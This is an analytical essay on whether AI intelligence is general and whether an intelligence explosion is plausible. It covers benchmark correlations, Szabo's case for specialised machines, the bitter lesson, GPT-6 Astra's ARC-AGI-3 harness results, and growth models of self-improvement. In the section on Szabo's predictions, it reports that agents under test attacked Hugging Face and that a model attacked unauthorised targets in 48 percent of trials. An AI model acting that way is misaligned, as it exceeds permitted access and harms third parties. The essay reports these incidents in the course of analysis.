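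Krakauer's most striking result is a correlation of 0.04 between HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of a general-knowledge test. He suggests that the two abilities are nearly independent. He doesn't say how many models this figure is based on, but nine had scores on all six tests he compared. With nine models, a true correlation between about −0.6 and 0.7 would be consistent with the result. MMLU-Pro also didn't exist when the early models came out, so the comparison leaves out most of the weak models that would have raised the correlation. Haznitrama and colleagues used a much larger sample, with three other coding tests in place of HumanEval. Their loadings imply correlations of about 0.7 or more between MMLU-Pro and each coding test.

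### Related models and similar tests

A sample of thousands of models contains less independent information than its size suggests, because many of the models are modified copies of others. Kearns's leaderboard had 4,576 models but only 64 architectures, or general designs. If 50 people each make a small change to the same strong model, the results will share most of its strengths, but a factor analysis will count them as 50 separate cases. Ilić and Gignac removed redundant models for this reason and still found a large general factor, so shared ancestry can't fully explain it.

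Developers also train most models on overlapping collections of text from the internet. Shared text can't cause differences between models that learn from it equally well, but the collections also vary in size and quality. A larger collection contains more mathematics, more programming and more history, so extra data can raise many scores together even when each subject depends on different pages.

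The correlation also depends on which tests are chosen. Haznitrama and colleagues selected benchmarks that are widely accepted as measures of model intelligence and that had scores from more than 100 models each. Such tests are probably more alike than a random selection of mental tasks. Nearly all of them are written questions or tasks on a computer, and companies know that buyers will use them to compare products. A company that tries to improve all ten scores before each release can create a correlation between abilities that have little else in common.

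Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models from 2025 a less familiar test, a version of Raven's matrices, in which the solver has to find the missing picture in a pattern. Scores on the picture version correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. People solved 81 percent of the puzzles on average. Qwen3-VL, a model that anyone can download, solved about 49 percent, and OpenAI's GPT-5 solved about 28 percent. But GPT-5 did slightly better than Qwen3-VL on separate tests of reading long texts and of switching between tasks.

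Ten models are too few for a precise estimate, and the combined score for all three psychological tests correlated at 0.86 with the standard benchmarks. The puzzles also test vision as well as reasoning. Still, the result shows that the 75 percent figure describes ten particular benchmarks, and a set with more pictures, physical tasks or long projects might give a lower one.

### What raises many abilities at once?

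People often call compute a confound in these studies, and it is one if the question is whether models have some general ability inside them. Forecasters, though, need to include its effect. If spending more on training improves programming, mathematics and the detection of sarcasm, developers can raise many abilities together, whether or not those abilities have anything in common within the model. A larger budget can likewise improve a school's physics, music and sport without the three departments sharing any general talent.

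The general factor in AI models is more relevant to engineering than the one in humans, because differences between models come largely from decisions that developers made and could make again. Nobody can choose to give an adult more of whatever causes the differences between people, which come mostly from their genes and their lives.

The evidence therefore counts against a strong version of Hanson's claim that broad improvement requires raising many capacities separately, because developers have found at least one general input that raises a wide range of measured abilities. It counts much less against his doubts that a single project could suddenly take over. Compute is expensive, the models behind these correlations differ enormously in size, and rivals can buy the same hardware.

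Hanson also doubts that anyone will find a powerful insight into thinking in general. A common factor doesn't show whether such insights exist, because a single deep insight and many small improvements would produce the same correlation between scores. A new model usually combines more compute with new data, a revised design and hundreds of small fixes. If half of those fixes help with mathematics and the other half with programming, both scores will rise at every release and correlate strongly across releases. Thomson explained the correlation between human test scores in the same way, with independent elements in place of small improvements.

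None of these factor analyses can separate the two possibilities, because they all use scores from finished models instead of varying the design while holding compute and data fixed. If the general factor mostly reflects compute, a machine trying to improve itself would have to acquire more hardware or get more out of the hardware it has. Acquiring hardware is slow and hard to hide. How much more the machine could get out of its existing hardware depends on how far training methods can improve, and benchmark scores don't measure that.

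## Are machines better described as collections of narrow skills?

In a 2011 blog post, Nick Szabo described machine intelligence as a collection of separate skills. He wrote that people have been moving bits of human intelligence into machines for centuries, one operation at a time. Mechanical calculators did arithmetic, vacuum tubes did logic, the mainframes of the 1950s and 1960s did accounting and linear algebra, and later computers did typesetting. Each operation had its own period of exponential growth, but Szabo saw no such growth in intelligence as a whole.

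He also noticed that a skill stops looking like intelligence once machines have it. At the start of the twentieth century, people considered mental arithmetic one of the main signs of a good mind. Machines now do quadrillions of additions for each one a person does in their head, and hardly anyone thinks about it.

The history is more complicated than Szabo suggests. From the 1950s onwards, the operations he lists mostly ran on the same kind of machine, the general-purpose computer, and they all got cheaper as computers did. An office that once owned an adding machine and a typewriter replaced both with one computer, which ran a separate program for each job. The software was still specialised, though, and Szabo expected it to stay that way.

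### Would a general machine lose in the market?

Szabo's forecast rests on the division of labour. Modern economies produce so much because people and firms specialise, and he expected machines to go further and become "hyper-idiot, hyper-savant" devices, brilliant at one thing and useless at the rest. He thought that even if somebody built a general intelligence, specialised machines would easily beat it in the market. In replies to readers he said the same about war, and predicted that all the important threats from computers would come from specialised software.

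People specialise for reasons that don't apply to software. Few surgeons also train as pilots, because each job takes years to learn and nobody can do both at once. A model that has learned two jobs can do both at the same time, because its owner can run as many copies as the hardware allows.

A general model may still cost more to run than a specialised program. Suppose a specialised program costs $1 million to develop and one cent per use, while an existing general model does the same task for ten cents. The program saves nine cents per use, so it pays for itself after about 11 million uses. Firms do far more payroll calculations than that, but they answer far fewer unusual letters of complaint. With costs like these, firms would buy specialised programs for common, well-defined tasks and use a general model for the enormous number of rare ones.

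Specialised machines are also awkward to work with. Szabo wrote that programmers spend most of their time on user interfaces and on getting data into a usable form, because people and computers communicate so badly. He used this to argue against runaway growth in machine intelligence, but this work is also a drawback of having many narrow programs, and a machine that can follow ordinary instructions reduces it.

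Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, make a more recent case for specialisation in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They argue that a system with limited resources does better at a few tasks than at many. Learning several tasks together can help if the tasks have a common structure, but it can hurt if they compete for the same capacity in the network. Their main example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and they say that the AI that does this shouldn't also be the one that folds our laundry.

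AlphaFold shows how good a specialist can be. To test whether a generalist would be worse, researchers would need to give a general system the same data and computing power. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that it would be worse, but they don't run such a test. They accept that a general system could match the specialist if it developed specialised parts and sent each task to the right one, as some large language models already do. For a forecaster, a machine that contained a protein expert and a laundry expert would count as general.

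### The cost of considering every possibility

Szabo had a second argument, from the theory of computation. It concerns AIXI, the theoretical agent that considers every computable environment it might be in. No computer can run AIXI, but its inventor, Marcus Hutter, designed a version with a time limit. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes how it would work:

1. Set a maximum length for programs, *l* bits, and a maximum time, *t*, that each one may use per step. Set a length for proofs too.
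2. Go through every possible proof of that length, and keep the programs that provably never overestimate the reward they will earn.
3. Discard any program longer than *l*.
4. At each step, run all the remaining programs. Each one proposes an action and claims a level of future reward.
5. Take the action with the highest claim.

By Hutter's ordering, the result is at least as intelligent as any program within the limits that has such a proof. But the time for each step grows in proportion to 2^*l* × *t*, so every extra bit of program length doubles it. If *l* is 100 bits, about the length of a dozen typed characters, there are about 10³⁰ possible programs. If the computer had to run each one for a billionth of a second, a single step would take about 40 trillion years. Checking the proofs beforehand would typically take even longer.

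Advance knowledge can greatly shorten such a search. A programmer who already knows 90 of the 100 bits has only 1,024 programs left to try. Szabo concluded that specialised methods can be exponentially faster than universal ones, and that computation theory therefore confirms what economists say about the division of labour.

He got one detail wrong when he wrote that the running time is exponential in the size of the environment. In Hutter's result, it is exponential in the length of the program. A vast environment doesn't necessarily need a long program. Chess has far more positions than anybody could list, but a short program can play it reasonably well.

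The larger problem is that Hutter's method searches blindly. Someone who has forgotten the code for a lock with four dials may have to try 10,000 combinations. If each dial clicks at the right digit, 40 tries are enough. Training a neural network is more like opening the lock that clicks, because the training program uses each error to work out which way to adjust the network's numbers. This doesn't guarantee the best answer, and it fails when near misses give no clue. Szabo compared universal learning with code-breaking, but code designers remove such clues on purpose. Most problems in medicine or engineering have plenty of clues, and a method that uses them can be very general without covering every environment that a computer could simulate.

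LeCun and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argued about the same distinction in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun said general intelligence doesn't exist and human intelligence only looks general to humans. He gave the example of chess, which he said people play badly because they can't remember enough possible moves. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but thought a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it more remarkable that people invented chess than that they play it imperfectly.

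Goldfeder and colleagues answered that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They are right, but this does little to weaken forecasts of an intelligence explosion, because science, politics, war and computer design are all within that fraction.

One of Szabo's readers asked why a general machine couldn't learn to use specialised tools, since humans are slow, inefficient generalists and still use tools they barely understand. Szabo answered that the machine would learn so slowly that it could master only a minute part of the economy and would end up as one more specialist. He added that humans are themselves collections of special-purpose ways of learning, partly inherited and partly picked up from other people. His answer depends on general learning being as slow in practice as it is in Hutter's design.

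### Is there a single machine to be intelligent?

In *Why intelligence isn't a thing*, from his newsletter AI Prospects, Eric Drexler objects to picturing AI as one big mind. He calls intelligence a resource for solving problems. Some systems solve mathematical problems, others design proteins, and developers can combine a vision model with a language model or a vehicle controller. They can run millions of copies of each, and models can pass tasks to other models. Drexler sees no sign that this pool of resources will merge into a single entity.

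Like Chollet, he separates the ability to learn from existing skill. We call children intelligent because they learn quickly, and adults because of what they can already do. An adult with a certain kind of amnesia may keep great expertise but learn nothing new. Learning and doing always go together in healthy people, but AI developers typically train a model first and put it to work afterwards.

In Drexler's account, AI can speed up its own development without a wilful machine that improves itself. He describes AI research as a set of tasks and observes that AI systems are doing more and more of them. If a pool of separate tools can speed up the production of better tools, those tools can speed it up further. Drexler accepts that someone could build powerful autonomous agents, but he thinks they would add surprisingly little, because other ways of organising AI are just as capable and easier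 to manage.

*It's not Intelligence*, a 2016 post on the blog Conscious Entities, divides intelligence differently, into computation, inventiveness and agency. The blogger was responding to a talk in which the writer Sam Harris warned that machines would keep getting better until they overtook people. The blogger replied that machines are getting better at computation, but that this may not help much with inventiveness or agency.

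The blogger doubted that inventiveness is a single capacity, because inventors depend so much on their circumstances. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection after studying tropical wildlife and reading Thomas Malthus on population. Hero of Alexandria could design a steam engine, but nobody in the ancient world could make a strong enough boiler. Humans might therefore already be inventive enough to progress at close to the maximum rate. However, strong boilers also had to be invented, so machines that were more inventive in many fields at once would also create more of the circumstances that inventions depend on.

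The blogger thought that machines still had no agency and that there was no level of it above the human one to reach, since a thing either is an agent or isn't. But behaviour varies by degree. A system may be able to pursue a goal for a minute or for a week, and it may need detailed instructions or none. One reader pointed out that a machine that imitated agency well enough would be just as dangerous as one that actually had it.

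The post's most useful point is that a machine can have some of these capacities without the others. If machines without goals of their own can calculate and invent, people can use them against machines that have goals. A rebellious machine would then have no automatic advantage, though it might still win by having more hardware or acting first.

### Bundles of correlations

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, thinks that critics of the concept of intelligence demand too much of the word. In Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), he says that a concept is a bundle of useful correlations. When Alexander says that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother, he means that Tyson would beat her at lifting weights, boxing, wrestling and gripping things. These claims are almost certainly either all true or all false, so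 one word can replace them. The word is less useful for comparing Tyson with the bodybuilder Arnold Schwarzenegger, because each may be better at some of these tasks. Similarly, Einstein was more intelligent than a toddler, but there may be no answer to whether he was more intelligent than Beethoven.

Alexander also says that "strength" would be a worthless concept if arm strength had nothing to do with grip strength and neither helped anyone win a fight. He reports that scores on the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, an American university entrance test, correlate at 0.72, while the grip strengths of a person's two hands correlate at 0.76. If these measurements are normally distributed, the student in a random pair with the higher mathematics score also has the higher verbal score about 76 percent of the time. In a random pair of people, the one with the stronger right hand also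 has the stronger left hand about 77 percent of the time.

By this standard, "intelligence" is a useful word for AI models too, since their benchmark scores usually correlate strongly. But Szabo could accept that and still expect specialised machines to beat general ones at their own tasks, just as a decathlete who is more athletic than most people will still lose the 100 metres to a sprinter.

Alexander argues that an intelligence explosion is a coherent idea, though he says he has shown no more than that. He imagines a box of steroids with a very tight lid. Anyone strong enough to open it can become stronger still, and this requires no mysterious essence of strength. He also gives real examples. People became clever enough to invent writing, which let them teach one another more, and they later learned to prevent iodine deficiency, which raised IQ scores slightly. But each of these is a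 single gain, and an explosion requires every gain to be enough to make another possible.

### The bitter lesson

The title of Alexander's post refers to *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019). Sutton writes that researchers have repeatedly tried to build human knowledge into their programs. This helps at first, but then progress slows, and eventually a simpler method that uses far more computing power overtakes them. The lesson is bitter because the losing researchers have often spent years on their own approach.

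His examples come from four fields:

- In chess, many researchers wrote programs that used human understanding of the game. The machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on a massive search through possible moves.
- In Go, the same thing happened 20 years later, when search combined with learning from self-play made the special knowledge unnecessary.
- In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained facts about words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract, starting with a competition in the 1970s.
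- In computer vision, early programs looked for edges and simple shapes. Neural networks that learn from examples, with very little built in, now perform much better.

Sutton attributes the pattern to the falling price of computation. Researchers tend to plan as if their computing power will stay about the same, which would make adding human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a program. But over slightly longer than a typical project, far more computing power becomes available, and search and learning are the methods that can keep using it.

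This history is strong evidence against building intelligence by hand, one operation at a time, as in Szabo's examples, but much weaker evidence against specialised machines. Sutton is writing about general *methods*, and several of his successful examples were extremely narrow systems. The program that beat Kasparov, for instance, could only play chess. Goldfeder and colleagues accept the bitter lesson for this reason. They distinguish researchers' knowledge of a subject from a system's focus on it. In future, researchers may need to know less about proteins to build a protein-folding system, but the system will still benefit from training specifically on proteins.

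Alexander therefore needs more evidence than Sutton's history, and he turns to language models. He recalls that respectable researchers in the 2000s and 2010s treated the idea of general intelligence as naive. Then OpenAI trained a very large network on a huge amount of text and got a model that could use language almost perfectly, apparently without help from linguistics. The larger GPT-4 beat GPT-2 at a wide range of tasks that nobody had programmed separately. Here the general method also produced a fairly general system, which is evidence against Szabo that chess programs can't provide.

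### The football quotient

In a published reply to Alexander, one writer imagines a "football quotient" (FQ) that adds up a player's scores for dribbling, shooting and other skills. FQ would be a decent measure of how good people are at football, though a goalkeeper might score badly and two players with the same FQ might have very different strengths. The writer thinks IQ is similar and has no objection to using it for people.

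The FQ becomes a problem when it has a written part and a physical part. People's scores on the two would probably correlate, since those who play football tend to learn the rules. But GPT-4 might score in the top 1 percent on the written part and zero on the physical one, because it can't play. A trained monkey might do the opposite. The writer argues that scores correlate in people because nearly everyone has working vision, memory, language and control of their body. An AI model may lack any of these. It might pass a bar exam but be unable to represent a client, because it forgets each meeting before the next.

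This is a good warning about comparing very different systems. We learn little by asking whether a language model is more intelligent than a self-driving car. But missing a part is different from lacking general ability, because developers can often add the part. The reply gives the example of a GPT-4 agent that could mine diamonds in Minecraft but couldn't build a house because it could hardly see. One commenter answered that this way of thinking about AI was becoming less sensible, because the impressive advances had come more from larger models and more training data than from new kinds of experience. The commenter expected the amount of computation to play a role in AI somewhat like that of *g* in people. They also thought the argument for an intelligence explosion would be only slightly weaker if intelligence were a list of abilities instead of one quantity.

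### One model, two scores

In September 2026, OpenAI released a model that makes the extreme version of Szabo's view hard to defend, because it is exceptionally good at things that would once have needed several separate programs. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model achieved the best results so far in software engineering, cybersecurity, science and using a computer. It scored 98 percent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The programmer Simon Willison lists some of OpenAI's reported security results, including 100 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 78.5 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

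Most of these figures come from OpenAI, which compares Astra with Sol, another general model. These comparisons show that Astra is broad, but they can't show whether it would beat a specialised system with the same budget. The *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* lists purpose-built competition entries separately from general models because those entries run under strict limits on computing power.

ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games based on Chollet's ideas, gives more independent evidence. Players get no instructions and have to work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, published its results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It tested Astra with two harnesses, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. Between moves, the standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes. OpenAI's harness,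 which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The same model could therefore score 62.7 or 99.9 percent on the same day. With the standard harness, Astra's score varies by 45 points depending on its reasoning effort, but with the Provider Adapter it varies by about 3. As TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Astra scored 34 points higher with no extra reasoning in OpenAI's harness than with maximum reasoning in the standard one. A student who loses most of their working after every question will look much worse at mathematics than one who keeps it.

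An uneven profile may thus come partly from the test conditions. Before Astra, Sol's results puzzled OpenAI. Sol had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, yet with the standard harness it scored only 7.8 percent on these games, all of which people can solve. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol did much better when it could retain its reasoning and condense its history. It then completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. But even three times 7.8 percent is less than a quarter, so limited memory probably explains only part of Sol's weakness.

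The games are also much simpler than most of the world. ARC Prize describes their rules as deterministic and their goals as closed-ended, and it doesn't claim that Astra is a human-level general intelligence. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, gave another example of unevenness in The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*. He said that current models were strong at code and mathematics but still couldn't learn from experience. LeCun similarly says that robots still can't do what any cat can in the physical world.

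Szabo's reader had asked why a general machine couldn't use specialised tools, and a third test showed one doing so. ARC Prize gave Astra a place to write and run its own code, and Astra built a set of tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it began with a route-finding program, then added one for combat, another for predicting how patrols would move and a fourth for checking its predictions against what happened. These programs were as narrow as anything Szabo described, and a general model had written them as it needed them.

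### How Szabo's predictions turned out

Szabo was most clearly wrong about language. He wrote that almost all the information people could feed to a computer, including all of Wikipedia, would be nearly meaningless to it. He also cited ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that had fooled some of its users, and observed that decades of faster hardware had hardly changed the proportion of people who could spot a machine. Language models now learn from text like Wikipedia's and can use what they learn to write programs and solve mathematical problems.

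Szabo's claim that a general system would be hopelessly uncompetitive has also failed. OpenAI sells Astra to individual subscribers and businesses, and customers use the same model for many kinds of work. Specialised products aren't necessarily disappearing, but Szabo had said that general systems wouldn't even come close to competing with them.

Some important dangers come from general-purpose systems. In July 2026, general-purpose agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task attacks targets it doesn't have permission to attack. Without OpenAI's usual safeguards, Sol did so 48 percent of the time. Astra never did in the same test. Specialised malware is also a threat, but it didn't have to become one "long before" general systems did.

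Szabo was more accurate about where progress would be fastest. He had worked with evolutionary algorithms, which generate many variations of a design and keep the best, and he knew that they need an accurate way to test each one. He noted that about 20 years of work by John Koza, a pioneer of the method, had produced only about 20 useful inventions, largely in electronics, where simulation is easy. So he expected much larger improvements in areas that computers can simulate well than elsewhere. Astra's near-perfect scores are in mathematics, computer security and puzzle games, where a program can usually check an answer quickly. Language is a partial exception, because models learned it from written examples, without a simulation of the people who wrote them.

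He was also right that specialised programs are more efficient at repeated tasks. Computers still do arithmetic with dedicated circuits, and Goldfeder and colleagues observe that it isn't very hard to write a program that beats the best human chess player. But Szabo assumed that a general machine would have to compete with such programs, whereas Astra writes them for itself. Its owner can use the general model to work out what a task requires and leave the repetitive part to efficient, narrow code.

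## Is the singularity argument special pleading?

Special pleading means exempting one case from a rule you accept elsewhere, without showing a relevant difference. A driver who ignores the speed limit because he is in a hurry is doing this, since most people who speed are in a hurry. An ambulance driver carrying a patient isn't, because few drivers have her reason for speeding and it outweighs the purpose of the limit.

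Most people who expect an intelligence explosion accept that research gets harder as a field matures, that fast growth usually slows, and that large organisations can't double their abilities at will, but they expect machines that improve machines to be an exception. Several critics object to this as special pleading, though they don't use the term. Hanson wrote in 2008 that people would offer "excuses" for treating the next singularity as an exception, just as they had once claimed that the old rules didn't apply to dot-com companies. Yudkowsky quotes this warning and replies to it at length in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Thorstad argues that recent history suggests improving AI is not an exception to the rule that research becomes less productive.

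To test the charge of special pleading, we have to name the rule, show that the case falls under it, and ask whether anyone has given a relevant difference. Whether a difference is relevant depends on why the rule holds. Milk goes sour within a week or two, but expecting frozen milk to last longer isn't special pleading, because freezing stops the bacteria that sour it. A critic who insisted that all milk goes sour in two weeks would make the opposite mistake, applying the rule where the reason for it is missing. A forecaster can give a relevant difference and still be wrong if the difference is too small to change the outcome.

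### The growth equation

One equation covers most of the positions in this dispute:

d*I*/d*t* = *kI*^*p*

Here *I* is intelligence, or at least the ability to improve AI (whether it has a meaningful unit is a separate question), and d*I*/d*t* is how fast it grows. The constant *k* sets the general pace. The exponent *p* describes how strongly current intelligence speeds up further growth, after allowing for improvements that may get harder to find.

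Suppose *I* starts at 1 and initially grows at 10 percent a year:

| *p* | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.3 years | 11.7 years | 16.6 years | Growth continues, but each doubling takes longer |
| 1 | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | Exponential growth |
| 2 | 5 years | 2.5 years | 1.25 years | Infinite after 10 years |

Nothing real becomes infinite, so in the last case the equation must stop being true before the ten years are up. Doubling *k* halves all the times in the table but doesn't change the pattern. So progress can be very fast with *p* below 1 and slow with *p* above 1.

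The philosopher Nick Bostrom used a model with *p* = 2 in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He assumed that design effort rises in proportion to the machine's intelligence and that the difficulty of further improvement falls in the same proportion. According to Thorstad, intelligence in this model grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

The computer scientist Ed Felten took nearly the opposite view in a 2018 post for Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy. He started with computer chess, where a player with an Elo rating 100 points above an opponent's should win 64 percent of the time. The ratings of the best programs had risen in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and algorithms had both improved exponentially.

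Felten argued that if designing machines is like chess, the growth rate of intelligence is proportional to the logarithm of intelligence. A rise in *I* from a thousand to a million would only double that rate. Intelligence at time *T* would grow like *T* log *T*, barely faster than a straight line. Between *T* = 100 and *T* = 1,000, it would rise about 15-fold, compared with tenfold for a straight line. In the long run, this is slower than the growth the equation gives for any *p* above zero. Felten found it very plausible that machine design has returns like these, but said we can't know for sure.

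### Research gets harder

Diminishing returns has the most evidence of the four rules that critics appeal to. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. In the 1950s, drug companies got more than 40 approved drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research, but by the 2000s they got less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, chip makers doubled the number of transistors on a circuit about every two years, but their research became 18 times less productive.

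Thorstad thinks using machines as researchers can't solve this, because the difficulty lies in the problem and not in whoever is working on it. He allows one small exception, which is that machines are good at storing knowledge, while human researchers have to spend more and more time learning what others have already discovered. But better researchers don't increase the number of discoveries left to make.

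Forecasters can accept all of this and still expect growth to accelerate. Chip performance doubled about 21 times from 1971 to 2014. If research productivity fell 18-fold over that time, each doubling took about a seventh more research effort than the one before. Now suppose, as in the speed explosion that Chalmers describes, that the researchers run on the chips they design, so that each doubling of chip performance also doubles the research effort available. The effort required still rises by only a seventh, so each doubling takes a little over half as long as the previous one.

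The difference is relevant because the rule covers what a given amount of research will produce, while the forecast is that the amount will grow because of the research itself. Yudkowsky makes a similar argument about Moore's law, the trend in transistor numbers: if difficulty rose steeply enough to prevent an explosion, human engineers couldn't have kept chips improving exponentially. His version leaves out the growth in research effort, but as the arithmetic shows, the sceptic's argument still fails when that growth is included.

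Yudkowsky supports his argument with an idea from the economist Robert Lucas. Economists had found that unemployment tended to be lower when inflation was higher. But when the US central bank accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment, firms and workers changed their expectations and the relationship shifted. Lucas concluded in 1976 that an observed trend may not survive a change in the conditions that produced it. Every trend in technology so far has come from people whose brains stayed about the same, so these trends may be poor evidence about how fast technology would progress if researchers' minds improved.

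Thorstad has two better replies than the fishing pond. The first is that intelligence grows more slowly than hardware improves. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent. Doubling the chips might therefore increase useful research by much less than a factor of two. This weakens the argument but doesn't necessarily defeat it, since in the chip example anything above a seventh of a doubling would be enough.

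His other reply is that bottlenecks limit how much faster a process can become. If nine tenths of a process can be speeded up without limit and the remaining tenth can't be speeded up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Making better chips requires mining materials, building factories and generating power, and faster thinking does little to shorten some of these steps. A tenfold speed-up would still be enormous, but it would happen only once. The objection holds unless machines can speed up every slow step or find improvements that don't depend on the slow ones.

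### What chess ratings leave out

Software is the best case for improvements that avoid the factories. Yudkowsky compares Deep Blue, rated around 2,700, with Deep Rybka 3, a later program that reached 3,202 with about a fifth of the computing power. A machine that could rewrite its own code might make similar progress without waiting for new hardware. But Felten already counts better algorithms among the inputs that grew exponentially while ratings rose linearly, so this doesn't refute him.

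*Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, replies that small improvements in ability can have large effects. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human chess player ever, reached a rating of about 2,882, and the program Komodo was rated 3,358 in 2016. That lead gives the program about 94 percent of the points in single games. If it wins each game with that probability, it wins a five-game match about 99.8 percent of the time. A horse can also win a race by a fraction of a second, and a shipping company that removes the last one or two percent of waste from its routes may drive its rivals out of business.

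A straight line in Elo ratings hides exponential growth in the odds of winning, because every extra 400 points multiplies those odds by ten. But Gwern's examples are about the consequences of an advantage, while Felten asked whether each improvement makes the next one easier. Beating every opponent doesn't help a chess program write its successor. Returns to small advantages are a good reason to worry about machines that are only slightly better than people at strategy or business, but they don't raise *p*.

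The essay also responds to the writer Ramez Naam, who argued that creating a mind twice as intelligent is probably more than twice as hard. If the difficulty rises with the square of intelligence, a machine twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design only a machine 1.4 times as intelligent as the team (the square root of 2), or about 70 percent as intelligent as itself. Gwern points out that this can't be literally right, since the machine could copy itself and get 100 percent. Naam's follow-up post is easier to defend. In it, a fixed amount of computation produces a smaller gain at each level, and progress levels off. Gwern accepts this if the amount of computation is fixed, but says that a capable machine would acquire more. Acquiring more would take money, time and other people's hardware, so the reply works better for a gradual takeoff than for one within days.

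### Fast growth slows down

Szabo's separate bursts of growth in machine skills fit a wider pattern of rapid growth that later levels off. Thorstad's example is world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A 1960 model implied that it would become infinite by 2026, but the United Nations now expects it to level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

Matter and energy are finite, so no forecaster can claim a permanent exemption from this rule, but few need one. Thorstad notes that some advocates of the singularity have in mind a machine 100 to 1,000 times as intelligent as a human. A thousandfold increase is only about ten doublings. Transistor counts doubled about 25 times between 1972 and 2022, so an exponential trend can continue well beyond ten doublings. Gwern observes that Vinge and Good never required endless growth either. For their purposes, it is enough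 that improvement stops well above the human level.

The dispute is therefore about where the limit is. Human brains are probably far from the physical limit on speed. Yudkowsky notes that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second and their signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light. He infers that thinking could run at least a million times faster without exotic computers. At that speed, the time from Socrates's birth to Alan Turing's death would pass in about 21 hours.

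There is much less evidence about the limits on the quality of thought. Gwern uses animals as a rough guide. A human has about 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as a cat's 760 million. Each extra neuron probably added less than the one before, yet humans can do far more than cats, including travel to the Moon. Large effects are therefore compatible with diminishing returns, but the comparison doesn't show how much another hundredfold increase would add. Neuron count is also an unreliable guide, since elephants have more than humans do, at 267 billion.

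Thorstad is right that a forecaster who needs ten doublings, about a thousandfold increase, should give a reason to expect ten. Recent growth isn't such a reason, because a curve that will flatten after two doublings can look just like one that will flatten after twenty. A forecaster who predicts a thousandfold increase only by extending a recent trend is exempting AI from the rule that growth flattens, without saying why AI is different. The physical limits on speed do provide a reason to treat AI differently, but only in forecasts of speed.

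### Firms don't explode

A large company can do things that no employee could do alone. It can hire better people, buy faster computers, reorganise itself and spend its profits on doing so again. Yet no company has improved itself explosively. Hanson, who counts Walmart as intelligent by his measure, said in 2023 that a firm can't become rich just by deciding to. Naam made a similar argument about corporations.

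The description of self-improving machines also fits companies, so forecasters need to explain why they expect a singularity from machines and not from companies. They usually start with copying, since a firm can make a thousand copies of a brilliant program but not of a brilliant engineer.

Copying is the easiest difference to establish, but Yudkowsky considers it the least important. As ways to add thinking power, he ranks adding more minds below making them faster or larger, and ranks both below designing them better. He argues that no number of chimpanzees could do a human's intellectual work, and he quotes a saying among programmers that nine women can't have a baby in one month. If he is right, a thousand copies of an engineer may be less useful than they sound, partly because they would tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes.

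The difference Yudkowsky relies on most is that a machine can change how it thinks. A company can change its staff and its procedures, but everyone it hires has a human brain. A program with access to its own code could use its gains to build a larger, faster or better-designed mind, which no person or firm has ever been able to do. This difference is clearly relevant to the rule about firms, but how much it matters is unknown. A program could have access to its code without knowing how to improve it, just as people can read the complete human genome but can't design a cleverer human.

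Explosive growth could also arise across several companies. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models AI developers that learn from one another. Suppose each of two companies turns one unit of improvement into 0.7 units of further improvement in its own work and 0.4 units in the other's. Neither would sustain growth alone, because 0.7 is less than 1. Together they turn every unit into 1.1, so each round of improvement is larger than the last. The history of individual firms therefore can't rule out accelerating growth across an industry. Such growth would be closer to the shared growth that Hanson expects than to one project overtaking the world.

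### Who has the burden of proof?

Thorstad and Felten both say that people who predict an intelligence explosion have to justify the prediction. Thorstad calls the prediction an extraordinary claim, meaning one that is implausible before we look at the specific evidence for it, and says such claims require extraordinary evidence.

The principle is sound, but it isn't independent of the other rules. If the claim is implausible because research gets harder and growth slows down, those facts have already lowered its probability, and a critic who lists them again as separate objections is counting them twice. The burden of proof also depends on the exact claim. Bostrom's thousandfold growth within 18 months needs far more support than the claim that machines will speed up AI research for a few years. A critic who confidently predicts that *p* will stay below 1 also needs evidence.

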